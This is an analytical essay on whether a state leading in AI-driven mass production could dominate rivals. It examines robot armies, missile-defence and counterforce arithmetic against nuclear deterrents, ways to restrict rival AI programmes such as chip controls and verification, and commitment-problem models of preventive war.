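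A 30-year lead would probably be enough to defeat a conventional army, if the leader had built the new weapons in large numbers. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks, with a much smaller technological lead over most Iraqi equipment. Biddle attributes the one-sided result to a combination of better weapons and Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions. A rival with AI officers as good as the leader's would make fewer such mistakes. The claim that doubling a rival's GDP would be enough to get a 30-year lead is weaker.

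### Armies without soldiers

Population has always limited the size of armies. At the end of the Second World War, about 12 million of 140 million Americans were in uniform, and the country could not have called up many more without leaving its factories short of workers. Binder argues that a state with a small population and an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a much more populous state without one. Many countries have enough raw materials to build such a base.

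Chips would be another limit. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, a million robot soldiers with human-level minds would need the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. A small drone can't carry even one H100, which uses up to 700 watts, more than many small drones use to fly. The drone would have to carry a simpler system or rely on a radio link that the enemy could jam. Much of a leader's extra AI would therefore be more useful for planning, design and supply than inside its cheapest weapons.

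Robot armies could also make the lesson of Vietnam and Afghanistan less relevant. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI might reduce the political damage of going to war and make war seem risk-free. A government that lost only machines could keep fighting much longer than one that had to justify soldiers' deaths to voters.

It could also send far more troops. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. In a country of 1.4 billion people, that would mean 28 million, more than ten times the size of any army today. In Binder's model of the American build-out, the number of robots passes 28 million between the fourth and eighth years, although production could well be slower. To succeed, occupiers also need local people to give them information and officials who are willing to work with them.

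## Could mass production defeat a nuclear deterrent?

North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but any American president considering an attack on it would have to weigh the risk of losing a city. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. As long as a rival has this capability, a country with a hundred times as many factories could defeat the rival's army and still lose millions of its own people. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if human-level AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival in Bostrom's sense, the leading country has to eliminate the rival's second-strike capability.

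*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), by the political scientist Daryl Press, gives three reasons why a nuclear deterrent is so difficult to defeat. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. Each one is so destructive that an attacker has to find nearly all of them. And most of the weapons that survive an attack will get through missile defences.

Experts disagree about how much retaliation a state must threaten to deter an attack. Optimists think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities deters almost anyone. Pessimists want heavy and nearly certain retaliation, because deterrence has to work in the worst crisis against the most reckless enemy. Governments have mostly built their own forces to the pessimists' standard. But a leading state that wants to coerce a rival should worry that the optimists are right, because then two or three surviving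 warheads would be enough to deter it.

### Shooting down 400 warheads

Suppose a rival launches 400 warheads and the leader fires four interceptors at each, every one with an independent 80% chance of success. A warhead escapes all four with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so on average 400 × 0.0016 = 0.64 warheads get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.9984⁴⁰⁰, or about 53%. A defence that stops 99.84% of warheads would therefore let at least one through nearly half the time.

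If shots were independent, a rich country could solve this problem by buying more interceptors. Firing six at each warhead would raise the chance of a perfect defence to 97%. Firing more could also make up for less reliable interceptors. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the interceptors that protect the United States hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests. At that success rate, eight shots are about as good as four at 80%. Firing eight at each of 400 warheads would take 3,200 interceptors, which would cost $224 billion at today's price of $70 million each, an amount the United States could afford now.

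Mass-produced interceptors would be a bad purchase, because they often fail for the same reason and because the rival can use decoys. The table shows how much these two problems matter if each shot at a correctly identified warhead works 80% of the time.

| Defence against 400 warheads | Interceptors fired | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shots at each | 1,600 | 0.64 | 53% |
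| Six shots at each | 2,400 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Six shots, with a 5% chance that one fault disables the whole system | 2,400 | 20 | 93% |
| Six shots, but sensors miss 2% of warheads | about 2,400 | 8 | under 0.1% |
| One shot at as many objects as possible, with nine decoys per warhead | 1,600 | 272 | practically zero |
| Four shots at every warhead and decoy | 16,000 | 0.64 | 53% |

A shared fault might be a design flaw in every interceptor, or the loss of a radar they all depend on. Adding interceptors fixes neither. With a 5% chance of total failure, an average of at least 20 warheads will get through, however many interceptors the leader builds.

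Decoys work because warheads spend most of their flight in space, where no air slows a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss, which would take about 1.25 shots per warhead instead of four. But the American Physical Society found that the United States has never tested its system this way and has no sensors that can reliably confirm that it has destroyed a warhead.

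Telling warheads from decoys is a problem of knowledge more than of production. Better sensors would help, but the defender also needs to know what the rival's decoys look like, and the rival has every reason to hide that. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, a talk by the chair of the physicists' study, puts American spending on missile defence over 70 years at more than $500 billion. The physicists expect many of the hard problems to remain unsolved for at least another 15 years. (Their forecast doesn't allow for millions of AI engineers.)

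### Interceptors in orbit

A missile is easier to identify in the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are still burning brightly. It also hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit destroys them all. But interceptors have to reach it within those few minutes, so for missiles launched from deep inside a large country, they would have to be in orbit already.

Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth to stop a given missile. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a system like Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration wants to build. As quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the office calculates that taking two shots at each of ten missiles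 would require 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Air resistance would pull them down after about five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. The space-based interceptors would cost $743 billion over 20 years, out of $1.2 trillion for the whole system. The office adds that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system with the missiles they have now.

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion, though this figure seems to cover fewer years and perhaps a smaller system. The general in charge told lawmakers that outside groups simply scale up the cost of older equipment, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Cheaper rockets have already lowered the cost. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports that they could reduce older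 estimates by up to 40%. They can't lower it much further, because launches make up less than 5% of the cost in the newer estimate.

Mass production would make a larger missile defence affordable. The budget office's figures imply a cost of about $3.7 billion a year for each missile in a simultaneous launch. If the cost rises in proportion, a defence against 400 missiles would need more than 300,000 interceptors in orbit and cost about $1.5 trillion a year, or 5% of American output. That estimate is too high if the rival's missiles are spread over a very large area, because different satellites would then be in range of different launch sites. After two doublings of output, the same defence would cost just over 1% of output. Factories would have to build more than 60,000 interceptors a year. SpaceX already builds a few thousand Starlink satellites a year, and machinery output could grow thirtyfold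 during the first doubling.

Having more interceptors would also give commanders more time to decide whether to fire. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles would take 16,000 orbiting interceptors if they fire almost automatically, or 36,000 if commanders get 30 seconds to decide. But an interceptor would still have to find the missile's body behind its bright exhaust and hit it while it accelerates. Nobody has shown that this works, and a leader would want to be sure it does before building 300,000 interceptors.

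### What a worse exchange rate costs

Paying for a defence against today's missiles isn't enough, because the rival can build more. The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the defence against it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against the defender. If both countries spend 1% of their output, a defender with an economy ten times as large can just keep up.

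The defender's cost disadvantage is far worse than ten to one. The American Physical Society estimates that for each additional missile, costing about $20 million, the builder of an orbital defence would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much. At that ratio, the United States could only just keep pace with North Korea if both countries spent the same share of their economic output on the contest.

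The $20 million covers only the missile, so the physicists' figure may be too pessimistic. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that replacing America's 400 silo-based missiles, along with their silos and command centres, would cost $141 billion. That is about $350 million per missile, or $12 million a year over 30 years. The budget office's estimate of $3.7 billion a year for each missile is still about 300 times as much.

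Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could reverse the cost ratio between interceptors and missiles. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment is engineering, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

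This argument works only if the rival lacks equally good AI. At a plateau in AI capability, engineering would become cheap for the rival too. If interceptors and missiles both fell to a tenth of their former price, the ratio between their prices would stay the same.

The leader would still have the advantage of experience in mass production. Defending against 400 missiles instead of ten means building 40 times as many interceptors, or doubling production 5.3 more times. If costs halve every three doublings, as they have across the economy, each interceptor would cost less than a third as much. That would lower the cost ratio from 300:1 to about 90:1. Commercial satellites suggest larger savings are possible. The physicists put the Starlink programme at about $3 million per tonne, including launch, compared with at least $32 million in the older estimates they use for interceptors. But they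 know of no military programme that has achieved such savings, and interceptors would have to be far more reliable than internet satellites.

### Finding the weapons before launch

Missile defence is much easier if an attack on the rival's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce, destroys most of the weapons before launch. If such an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the 400 warheads, four independent shots at each of the remaining 40 would stop them all 94% of the time.

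States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and building many of them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that technology is weakening the first two protections. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Better accuracy also lets an attacker aim several warheads at one silo with less risk that the first explosion will ruin the others.

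Silos are the part of a rival's arsenal most vulnerable to a leader that can mass-produce weapons. They can't move, their locations are known, and the technology to destroy them exists. The leader would need only more warheads, provided the missiles were still in their silos when the warheads arrived.

Lorries that carry missiles are harder targets because they move. A few satellites give the attacker occasional snapshots, while a very large number could watch almost continuously. The area where a lorry might be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it, so ten times as many satellites, passing ten times as often, would shrink the search area a hundredfold. AI can already sort through such images faster than human analysts. Beyond some point, though, more satellites stop helping, because the lorry can still move while the weapon is on its way.

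In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said a defender could respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. None of this requires advanced AI. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

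Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine is quieter than the ocean around it. Submarines sometimes collide because neither crew detects the other.

As a rough calculation, suppose submarines can hide in 100 million square kilometres of ocean and each mass-produced sensor can detect one within 10 kilometres. Each sensor covers 314 square kilometres, so the leader would need about 320,000. Argo, the world's main network of drifting ocean floats, has around 4,000. If each sensor costs $1 million and lasts five years, the network would cost about $64 billion a year, which a large economy could afford even today.

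The answer depends almost entirely on the detection range, which varies with the water and which navies keep secret. If quieter submarines halved the range to 5 kilometres, the leader would need four times as many sensors. At 1 kilometre, the leader would need 32 million. More sensors also produce more false alarms. If each of the 320,000 sensors needed at 10 kilometres raised one false alarm a month, analysts would face more than 10,000 a day while looking for perhaps a dozen submarines.

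Mass production helps an attacker least close to the Russian and Chinese coasts, where those countries' submarines mostly operate, because the defender can remove foreign sensors there and lay its own. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years or more.

At times during the Cold War, however, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to Lieber and Press. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. The United States therefore had advantages in quality and geography that a country leading by scale might not have. Even then, it was never confident enough to try disarming the Soviet Union.

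### Getting all of them at once

A disarming attack has to destroy nearly every weapon at once. China has about 112 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, by the count the American Physical Society uses. If an attacker had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 32%. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be worse than missing all 112 launchers.

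An attacker can't rehearse its plan against the real nuclear forces. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. More sensors would improve the estimate, but the president would still risk losing several cities by relying on a system that had never been used for this before.

Cutting the rival's leaders off from their forces is no more promising for the side whose advantage is quantity. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible approach, but it depends on finding a flaw that the defender's AI has missed, and if AI capability has plateaued, the defender's AI is just as good at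 finding flaws.

If both sides have equally good AI, it is also harder to predict whether nuclear forces could stay hidden. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection, which would preserve deterrence. Press replies that AI is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve with more data. He adds that even sceptics expect governments to become less confident that their forces would survive. A country with more chips could analyse more data, but the defender would need to deceive it about only a few dozen objects.

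If the leader needed new physics to detect submarines through seawater, its extra AI researchers might find it sooner, but a useful method might not exist. Growth forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting when submarines will become vulnerable, though they are much more useful for predicting when a country could afford a very large number of interceptors.

### The rival's replies

A threatened state can build more warheads. The United States had about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, a doubling every 20 months with the industry of the time. In an automated build-out, electricity supply takes four to eight years to double for the first time, so an arsenal could grow faster than the leader's economy. A rival short of plutonium or enriched uranium would first need several years to expand its supply. The American Physical Society reports that China may be building several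 hundred new silos, possibly to make a disarming strike harder.

The number of doublings needed to outspend such a rival depends on the cost-exchange ratio and on how hard each side tries. Starting from economies of equal size, the leader has to pull ahead by this many doublings:

| Cost of defence per dollar of added offence | Both spend the same share of output | Leader spends ten times the rival's share |
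|---|---|---|
| $30 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| $100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| $300 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 6.6 |

Only growth relative to the rival counts. A two-year head start provides two doublings when economies double every year, but less than one during the early build-out. With yearly doubling, that lead would be enough only if the ratio fell to around $30 and the leader spent ten times as large a share of its output as the rival. In the fastest case considered earlier, redesigned factories double every four months, so a two-year lead provides six doublings. That would be enough even at a ratio of $300 if the leader tried much harder than the rival. However, a rival that feared for its survival would probably raise its own spending before the leader's share reached ten times its own.

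The rival could also avoid the missile defence. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, neither of which flies through space. The leader would need sensors and weapons along its coasts as well as in orbit. It could probably mass-produce those too, but the rival would choose where to add the next threat, so the leader would have to defend everywhere.

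The cheapest countermeasure is a policy of launch on warning, which requires no new weapons. A state with this policy fires its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. The leader's more accurate warheads may then hit only empty silos, and its missile defence would have to handle the whole arsenal instead of what survived a first strike.

Launch on warning also makes an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalvani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, warn that states worried about their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch. Horowitz (2026) argues that a state with less confidence in its second strike is more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A leading state building hundreds of thousands of interceptors would create these dangers years before the interceptors could protect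 it, and would give its rival a reason to strike early.

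## What could a leader by scale do to stop rival AI programmes?

A leader that can't disarm a nuclear rival could still restrict its access to chips, pay it to limit its AI programme, or cut off trade with it. All of these options are expensive, and their benefit is unclear when AI intelligence has plateaued, since the rival's AI is no smarter than the leader's.

### Reasons to act at a plateau

The leader might fear that a rival that reinvests more could one day outproduce it. This worry is greatest when the rival is catching up, which is also when the leader is losing the margin it needs to intervene. If both grow at the same rate, the leader keeps the same proportional lead without doing anything.

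Misuse of AI is a separate worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that governments could use AI to repress their people without human enforcers and that individuals could use it to make biological weapons. Keeping a rival short of chips might make mass surveillance more expensive, but it would hardly hinder a small group designing a pathogen.

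The rival might also lose control of its AI, and the leader runs the same risk with its own. If AI capability had plateaued, the leader would have systems as capable as the rival's runaway ones and more of them, so it would have a fair chance of containing the damage.

The strongest reason to stop a rival is that the plateau in AI intelligence may not last, and the rival could suddenly leap ahead. Suppose the leader would lose one year's output if a rival broke through, and preventing this takes 5% of output every year. Prevention is then worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a breakthrough is above 5%. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for such cases, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after n years without a breakthrough. It is 20% after three years and 5% after 18, when prevention stops being worthwhile.

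If the breakthrough would cost ten years' output, a leader following the same rule would continue for almost two centuries. A scientific explanation of why AI had levelled off would shorten the wait. Still, a government that feared complete defeat might never feel sure enough to stop.

The usual case for holding back rivals assumes a short race. Amodei opposes selling chips to China because he thinks the critical period for building powerful AI is probably the next several years and each generation of AI can help build the next. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, observes that the case for chip controls depends on transformative AI arriving within two or three years. If AI capabilities plateau, a three-year delay only means that the rival reaches the same ceiling three years later.

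### The entente

The main proposal of this kind is the "entente", which Amodei described in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrowing the name from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

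If AI intelligence plateaus, the coalition's offer of benefits is weaker, because a rival with equally good AI doesn't need the coalition's models. The coalition would have to offer chips, manufactured goods or access to its markets instead, and its military superiority would have to come from quantity. Amodei hoped that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, but without AI that keeps improving itself, they would have to do so by growing faster or holding others back.

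The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente would almost certainly lead China to match it, and that both sides would neglect safety until they lost control of their AI. That danger is smaller if AI stops at human level, although millions of uncontrolled AI workers could still do enormous harm. Tegmark would rather see the United States and China each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, then together press other countries to do the same. The two have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so together they could enforce a limit on other countries far more easily than either could enforce one on its rival.

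Amodei has since changed the plan's pace more than its methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capability, partly on the grounds that such a lead would make China more willing to negotiate on safety. By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI's improvement and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and supports both talks with China and continued export controls.

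If AI quality plateaus, a lead of 12 to 24 months disappears once the follower reaches the ceiling. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why Amodei treats AI models as decisive but gives little weight to manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. That objection is much stronger when everyone's models are equally good. At a plateau, an entente would have to restrict machine tools and power equipment as well as chips.

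### Six ways to hold a rival back

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how far ahead the leader has to be.

| Option | What the leader must control | How long it must last | Who can evade it | Does scale alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and equipment | The few firms that make them | Until the rival makes its own, then it fails | Smugglers, cloud customers, disloyal suppliers | No |
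| Buy up supply | More money than the rival will spend | Every year's new output | The rival's own producers | Yes, if others will sell |
| Pay for restraint | Goods the rival wants | As long as the restraint | The rival, by cheating | Partly |
| Exclude from trade | Most other countries' trade policy | Many years | Neutral countries | Only for a very large bloc |
| Blockade | Sea, air and land routes | Many years | Neighbours and domestic producers | Partly |
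| Use force | The battlefield, and the risk of retaliation | Repeated attacks or an occupation | Hidden and rebuilt sites | Not against a nuclear power |

Denying rivals chips requires the smallest lead in scale because it depends on controlling a bottleneck. The Netherlands has a small economy, but it could halt sales of the most advanced lithography machines by itself. The United States needs other countries' help, despite its much larger economy. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that the Biden administration had to negotiate its controls with close allies that are important in the chip industry.

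Western countries ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, through a committee called CoCom. Such a system can fail if even one company breaks the rules. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

A ban on chip exports also has to survive changes of policy at home. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Within weeks, American officials replaced a presumption of denial for advanced chip exports to China with case-by-case review, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*. The government would take 25% of the proceeds from sales of one Nvidia chip model. A government that wants this revenue will find it hard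 to keep up a ban for decades.

The leader could use its larger economy most directly by buying up the supply of chips. At Binder's lower server price of $275,000, all of Nvidia's 2026 chips would cost about $200 billion, or less than 1% of American output. But the leader would have to buy again every year, and high prices would attract new producers. In the Second World War, the Allies bought tungsten in Spain and Portugal to keep it from Germany. Prices soared, miners produced more, and Germany still obtained some. Spain cut its exports sharply in 1944 only after the Allies had also stopped its oil supplies. Buying up chips would have even less effect on a rival that makes its own.

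Paying a rival to hold back requires a larger lead. Suppose the leader is R times as large as the rival, both could grow equally fast, and the rival agrees to stay at its present size. If the rival's present output is 1, then after t doublings the leader's output is R × 2^t and the rival has given up 2^t − 1. To replace that output in full, the leader would have to give the rival a share of its own output that approaches 1/R as t grows. A leader four times as large would eventually pay about a quarter of its output, and one a hundred times as large would pay about 1%.

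But money can't replace the security the rival gives up. Once the rival has fallen far behind, it can't force the leader to keep paying. The leader also takes a risk if it pays in technology. Amodei compared the entente's offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Paying in finished goods would give the rival less to build on.

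Trade exclusion fails if enough countries refuse to join. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, countries with more than half of world output restricted trade with it. Russia's economy shrank slightly that year and grew again the next, helped by oil sales to China and India and by traders who rerouted Western goods through its neighbours. China would be much harder to isolate, since it is the largest trading partner of most countries.

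A leader could also threaten to cut off neutral countries, but that would make the policy far more expensive. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a mild version by capping exports of computing power to most of the world. CNAS (2025) calls the caps unprecedented. The Trump administration rescinded them within months. Forethought adds that shutting fellow democracies out of trade, and so making everyone poorer, would conflict with many Americans' values.

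A blockade would stop neutral ships as well as those of willing partners, and is normally an act of war. A leader could mass-produce the ships, drones and sensors for it, but China could still import goods overland because it borders 14 countries. A blockade would also hurt a rival's heavy industry more than its AI. China imports most of its oil and iron ore, which need huge fleets of tankers and bulk carriers, while one large cargo plane could carry several thousand AI chips with their servers.

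The rival would look for substitutes too. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the Haber-Bosch process, which freed Germany's explosives industry from natural saltpetre. It helped Germany fight for four years under a British blockade. A modern rival could set millions of AI engineers to work on replacing its imports.

A leader could destroy a rival's equipment by force, but the rival would still know how to rebuild it. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or bomb the project. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, reads them as expecting well-resourced sabotage to delay a project by months, and doubts it would achieve even that. As AI does and checks more of the work, human saboteurs would find it harder to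 do damage.

If a rival doubles its output every year, a six-month delay leaves it about 30% smaller than it would have been. To stop its growth, the leader would have to cause another six-month delay every six months. Destroying a chip plant would set the rival back further, because a new one takes years to build. But it would be an open attack on a major industry, and a nuclear-armed rival might respond with nuclear weapons. Force has sometimes led weaker states to expand their programmes. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme.

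Threats of force are also hard to believe at a plateau. thezvi notes that several countries acquired nuclear weapons because nobody was willing to go far enough to stop them, although a bomb test is an obvious event. A robot industry grows gradually, so a leader has no comparable event to respond to. Pruet and colleagues argue that the weaker side has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually. A leader that will still be ahead next year has even less reason to attack.

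### Outgrowing a rival instead of stopping it

In Davidson's path to dominance, the leader outgrows everyone else without any of these confrontations. The Forethought essay raises the possibility of American companies gradually buying most of the world's physical capital and instructing their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology. But other governments could block the purchases, or use someone else's AI if AI capabilities had plateaued.

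A leader that outgrows a rival need not fear that the rival will become larger, but it still has other reasons to stop the rival's AI programme. A country with 1% of world output could still run millions of AI workers, and it could misuse them, lose control of them or have them search for a way past the plateau.

### Why the ban has to continue

No single act can permanently stop rival programmes, because anyone with enough chips can still reach human-level AI. If the plans and trained models have spread, a group could do the work of about 130 employees with one eight-chip server. A complete ban on human-level AI would therefore require controlling individual servers everywhere, permanently. A cap on the size of AI programmes would be more practical, because the leader could ignore small ones.

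Even a cap becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that twice as many groups can afford a programme just above the cap each time its cost halves, and that each group costs the same to police. Suppose also that chip production grows in step with the leader's economy. The table shows how the share of output that the leader spends on enforcement changes each time its economy doubles.

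| How quickly computing gets cheaper | Everyone else stays the same size | Everyone else grows as fast as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost halves every three doublings of production, like most goods | Falls to 0.63 of its old level | Rises 1.26-fold |
| Cost halves with every doubling | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Cost halves every fifth of a doubling, like chips in the past | Rises 16-fold | Rises 32-fold |

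In the top row, ten doublings would cut the enforcement burden to 1% of its original share if the rest of the world stood still, but raise it tenfold if the rest of the world kept pace. In the bottom row, a leader that began by spending 0.1% of its output on enforcement would spend about a quarter of it after two doublings, even if the rest of the world stood still. Chips can't keep getting cheaper at that rate for long, because much of the past improvement came from shrinking transistors, which has physical limits.

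The burden of enforcement might be lighter because cheaper computing also makes AI inspectors cheaper. If inspection needed only computing, a fall in computing prices that doubled the number of suspects and halved the cost of inspecting each one would leave the total cost unchanged. Enforcement would then take a constant share of the leader's output if the rest of the world kept pace with the leader, and a falling share if it didn't. But the leader also needs access to foreign sites and a willingness to punish violators, and better chips don't make either easier to secure.

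The leader could slow the fall in computing prices abroad by keeping its best chips and chip-making equipment at home, but it would lose export income and depend on every other supplier doing the same. The burden would also be greatest relative to output early in the build-out, when output would grow slowly and computing would probably keep getting cheaper.

### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

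A leader may be able to make a rival promise to stop its AI programme but be unable to tell whether it has stopped. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and backed the demand with inspections, sanctions and the threat of American force. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stockpile and kept poor records. The United States invaded in 2003, convinced that Iraq still had such weapons, and found no active programmes.

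Large AI programmes would be easier to find than hidden weapons. If each server draws 12 kilowatts, AI doing the work of ten million employees would need about 920 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites and power records would probably reveal a programme of that size. A research programme doing the work of 130,000 employees would need only 12 megawatts and could be mistaken for part of a factory. Pruet and colleagues warn that scientific advances made in a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside.

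josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. A larger economy can pay for more satellites and analysts, but it can't mass-produce cooperation. Inspectors would need to count chips and check what they were doing, inside buildings that might also hold military secrets.

amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that technical tools could let the two countries limit AI without trusting each other, as verification did for nuclear weapons. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare such measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity for this kind of coordination. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the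 Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that combines the technical skill, security powers and access to top leaders needed for an enforceable agreement.

Pruet and colleagues suggest a measure called National Inference Compute, which would record how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce. A treaty could cap it to limit each side's AI workforce. But the cap wouldn't stop a small laboratory from looking for a way past the plateau, the discovery a leader would have most reason to fear. To prevent that search, the leader would have to inspect almost every research computer in the rival's territory, which few governments would accept unless they had been defeated in war.

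## Would rivals wait while the leader pulled ahead?

A rival that expects to face demands like these after falling behind has a reason to fight while it is still strong. The leader could promise never to make them, but nobody could enforce that promise once the leader was much stronger than everyone else.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is the commitment problem. No court can enforce agreements between states, so a deal fails if one side will later have both the strength and the incentive to break it.

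Suppose two countries are dividing a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit a year, such as influence over a region and its trade. Both value each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Each side would lose 1 unit by fighting a war, a tenth of the prize's total value, and the winner would take everything from then on. The follower would have a 40% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from next year.

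If the follower fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If it waits, the leader can give it at most all of this year's benefits, worth 1. Next year fighting will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the follower, so the leader will no longer need to offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, and the follower attacks. Both sides would have done better if the follower had kept 35% of the prize forever, but the leader would have no reason to keep sharing it once it had a 90% chance of winning a war.

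The follower in this example attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. It might do so even if it expects no invasion and understands the leader's motives. A leader can therefore provoke a war by growing, without intending any hostility.

The result depends on how destructive the war would be. If war did each side damage equal to half the prize, fighting now would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1 to the follower, and it would accept almost any peace. With these odds, it attacks only if the damage it would suffer is less than three-tenths of the prize. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. Nuclear weapons can therefore also protect the leader as it pulls ahead, because the follower can't bomb the leader's new factories without risking its own cities.

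This protection is weaker if the follower expects something worse than losing the prize. In the example, the worst possible peace is worth zero, but a government that feared losing its independence might value that peace far below zero and accept a much greater risk of nuclear war.

### Slow growth and sudden rearmament

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, peace saves 2 units. The leader could expect 5 from fighting now and 8 from fighting next year, which is worth 7.2 today. The shift of 2.2 is just large enough to cause a war.

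A slower shift is easier to bargain over, because the follower is still fairly strong next year and the leader still has to offer it something. The table shows the same fall in the follower's chance of winning, from 40% to 10%, spread evenly over longer periods.

| How long the fall takes | Value to the follower of fighting next year | What the leader must give it this year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
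| 1 year | 0 | 3 | War |
| 3 years | 2 | 1.2 | War |
| 4 years | 2.25 | 0.975 | Peace |
| 6 years | 2.5 | 0.75 | Peace |

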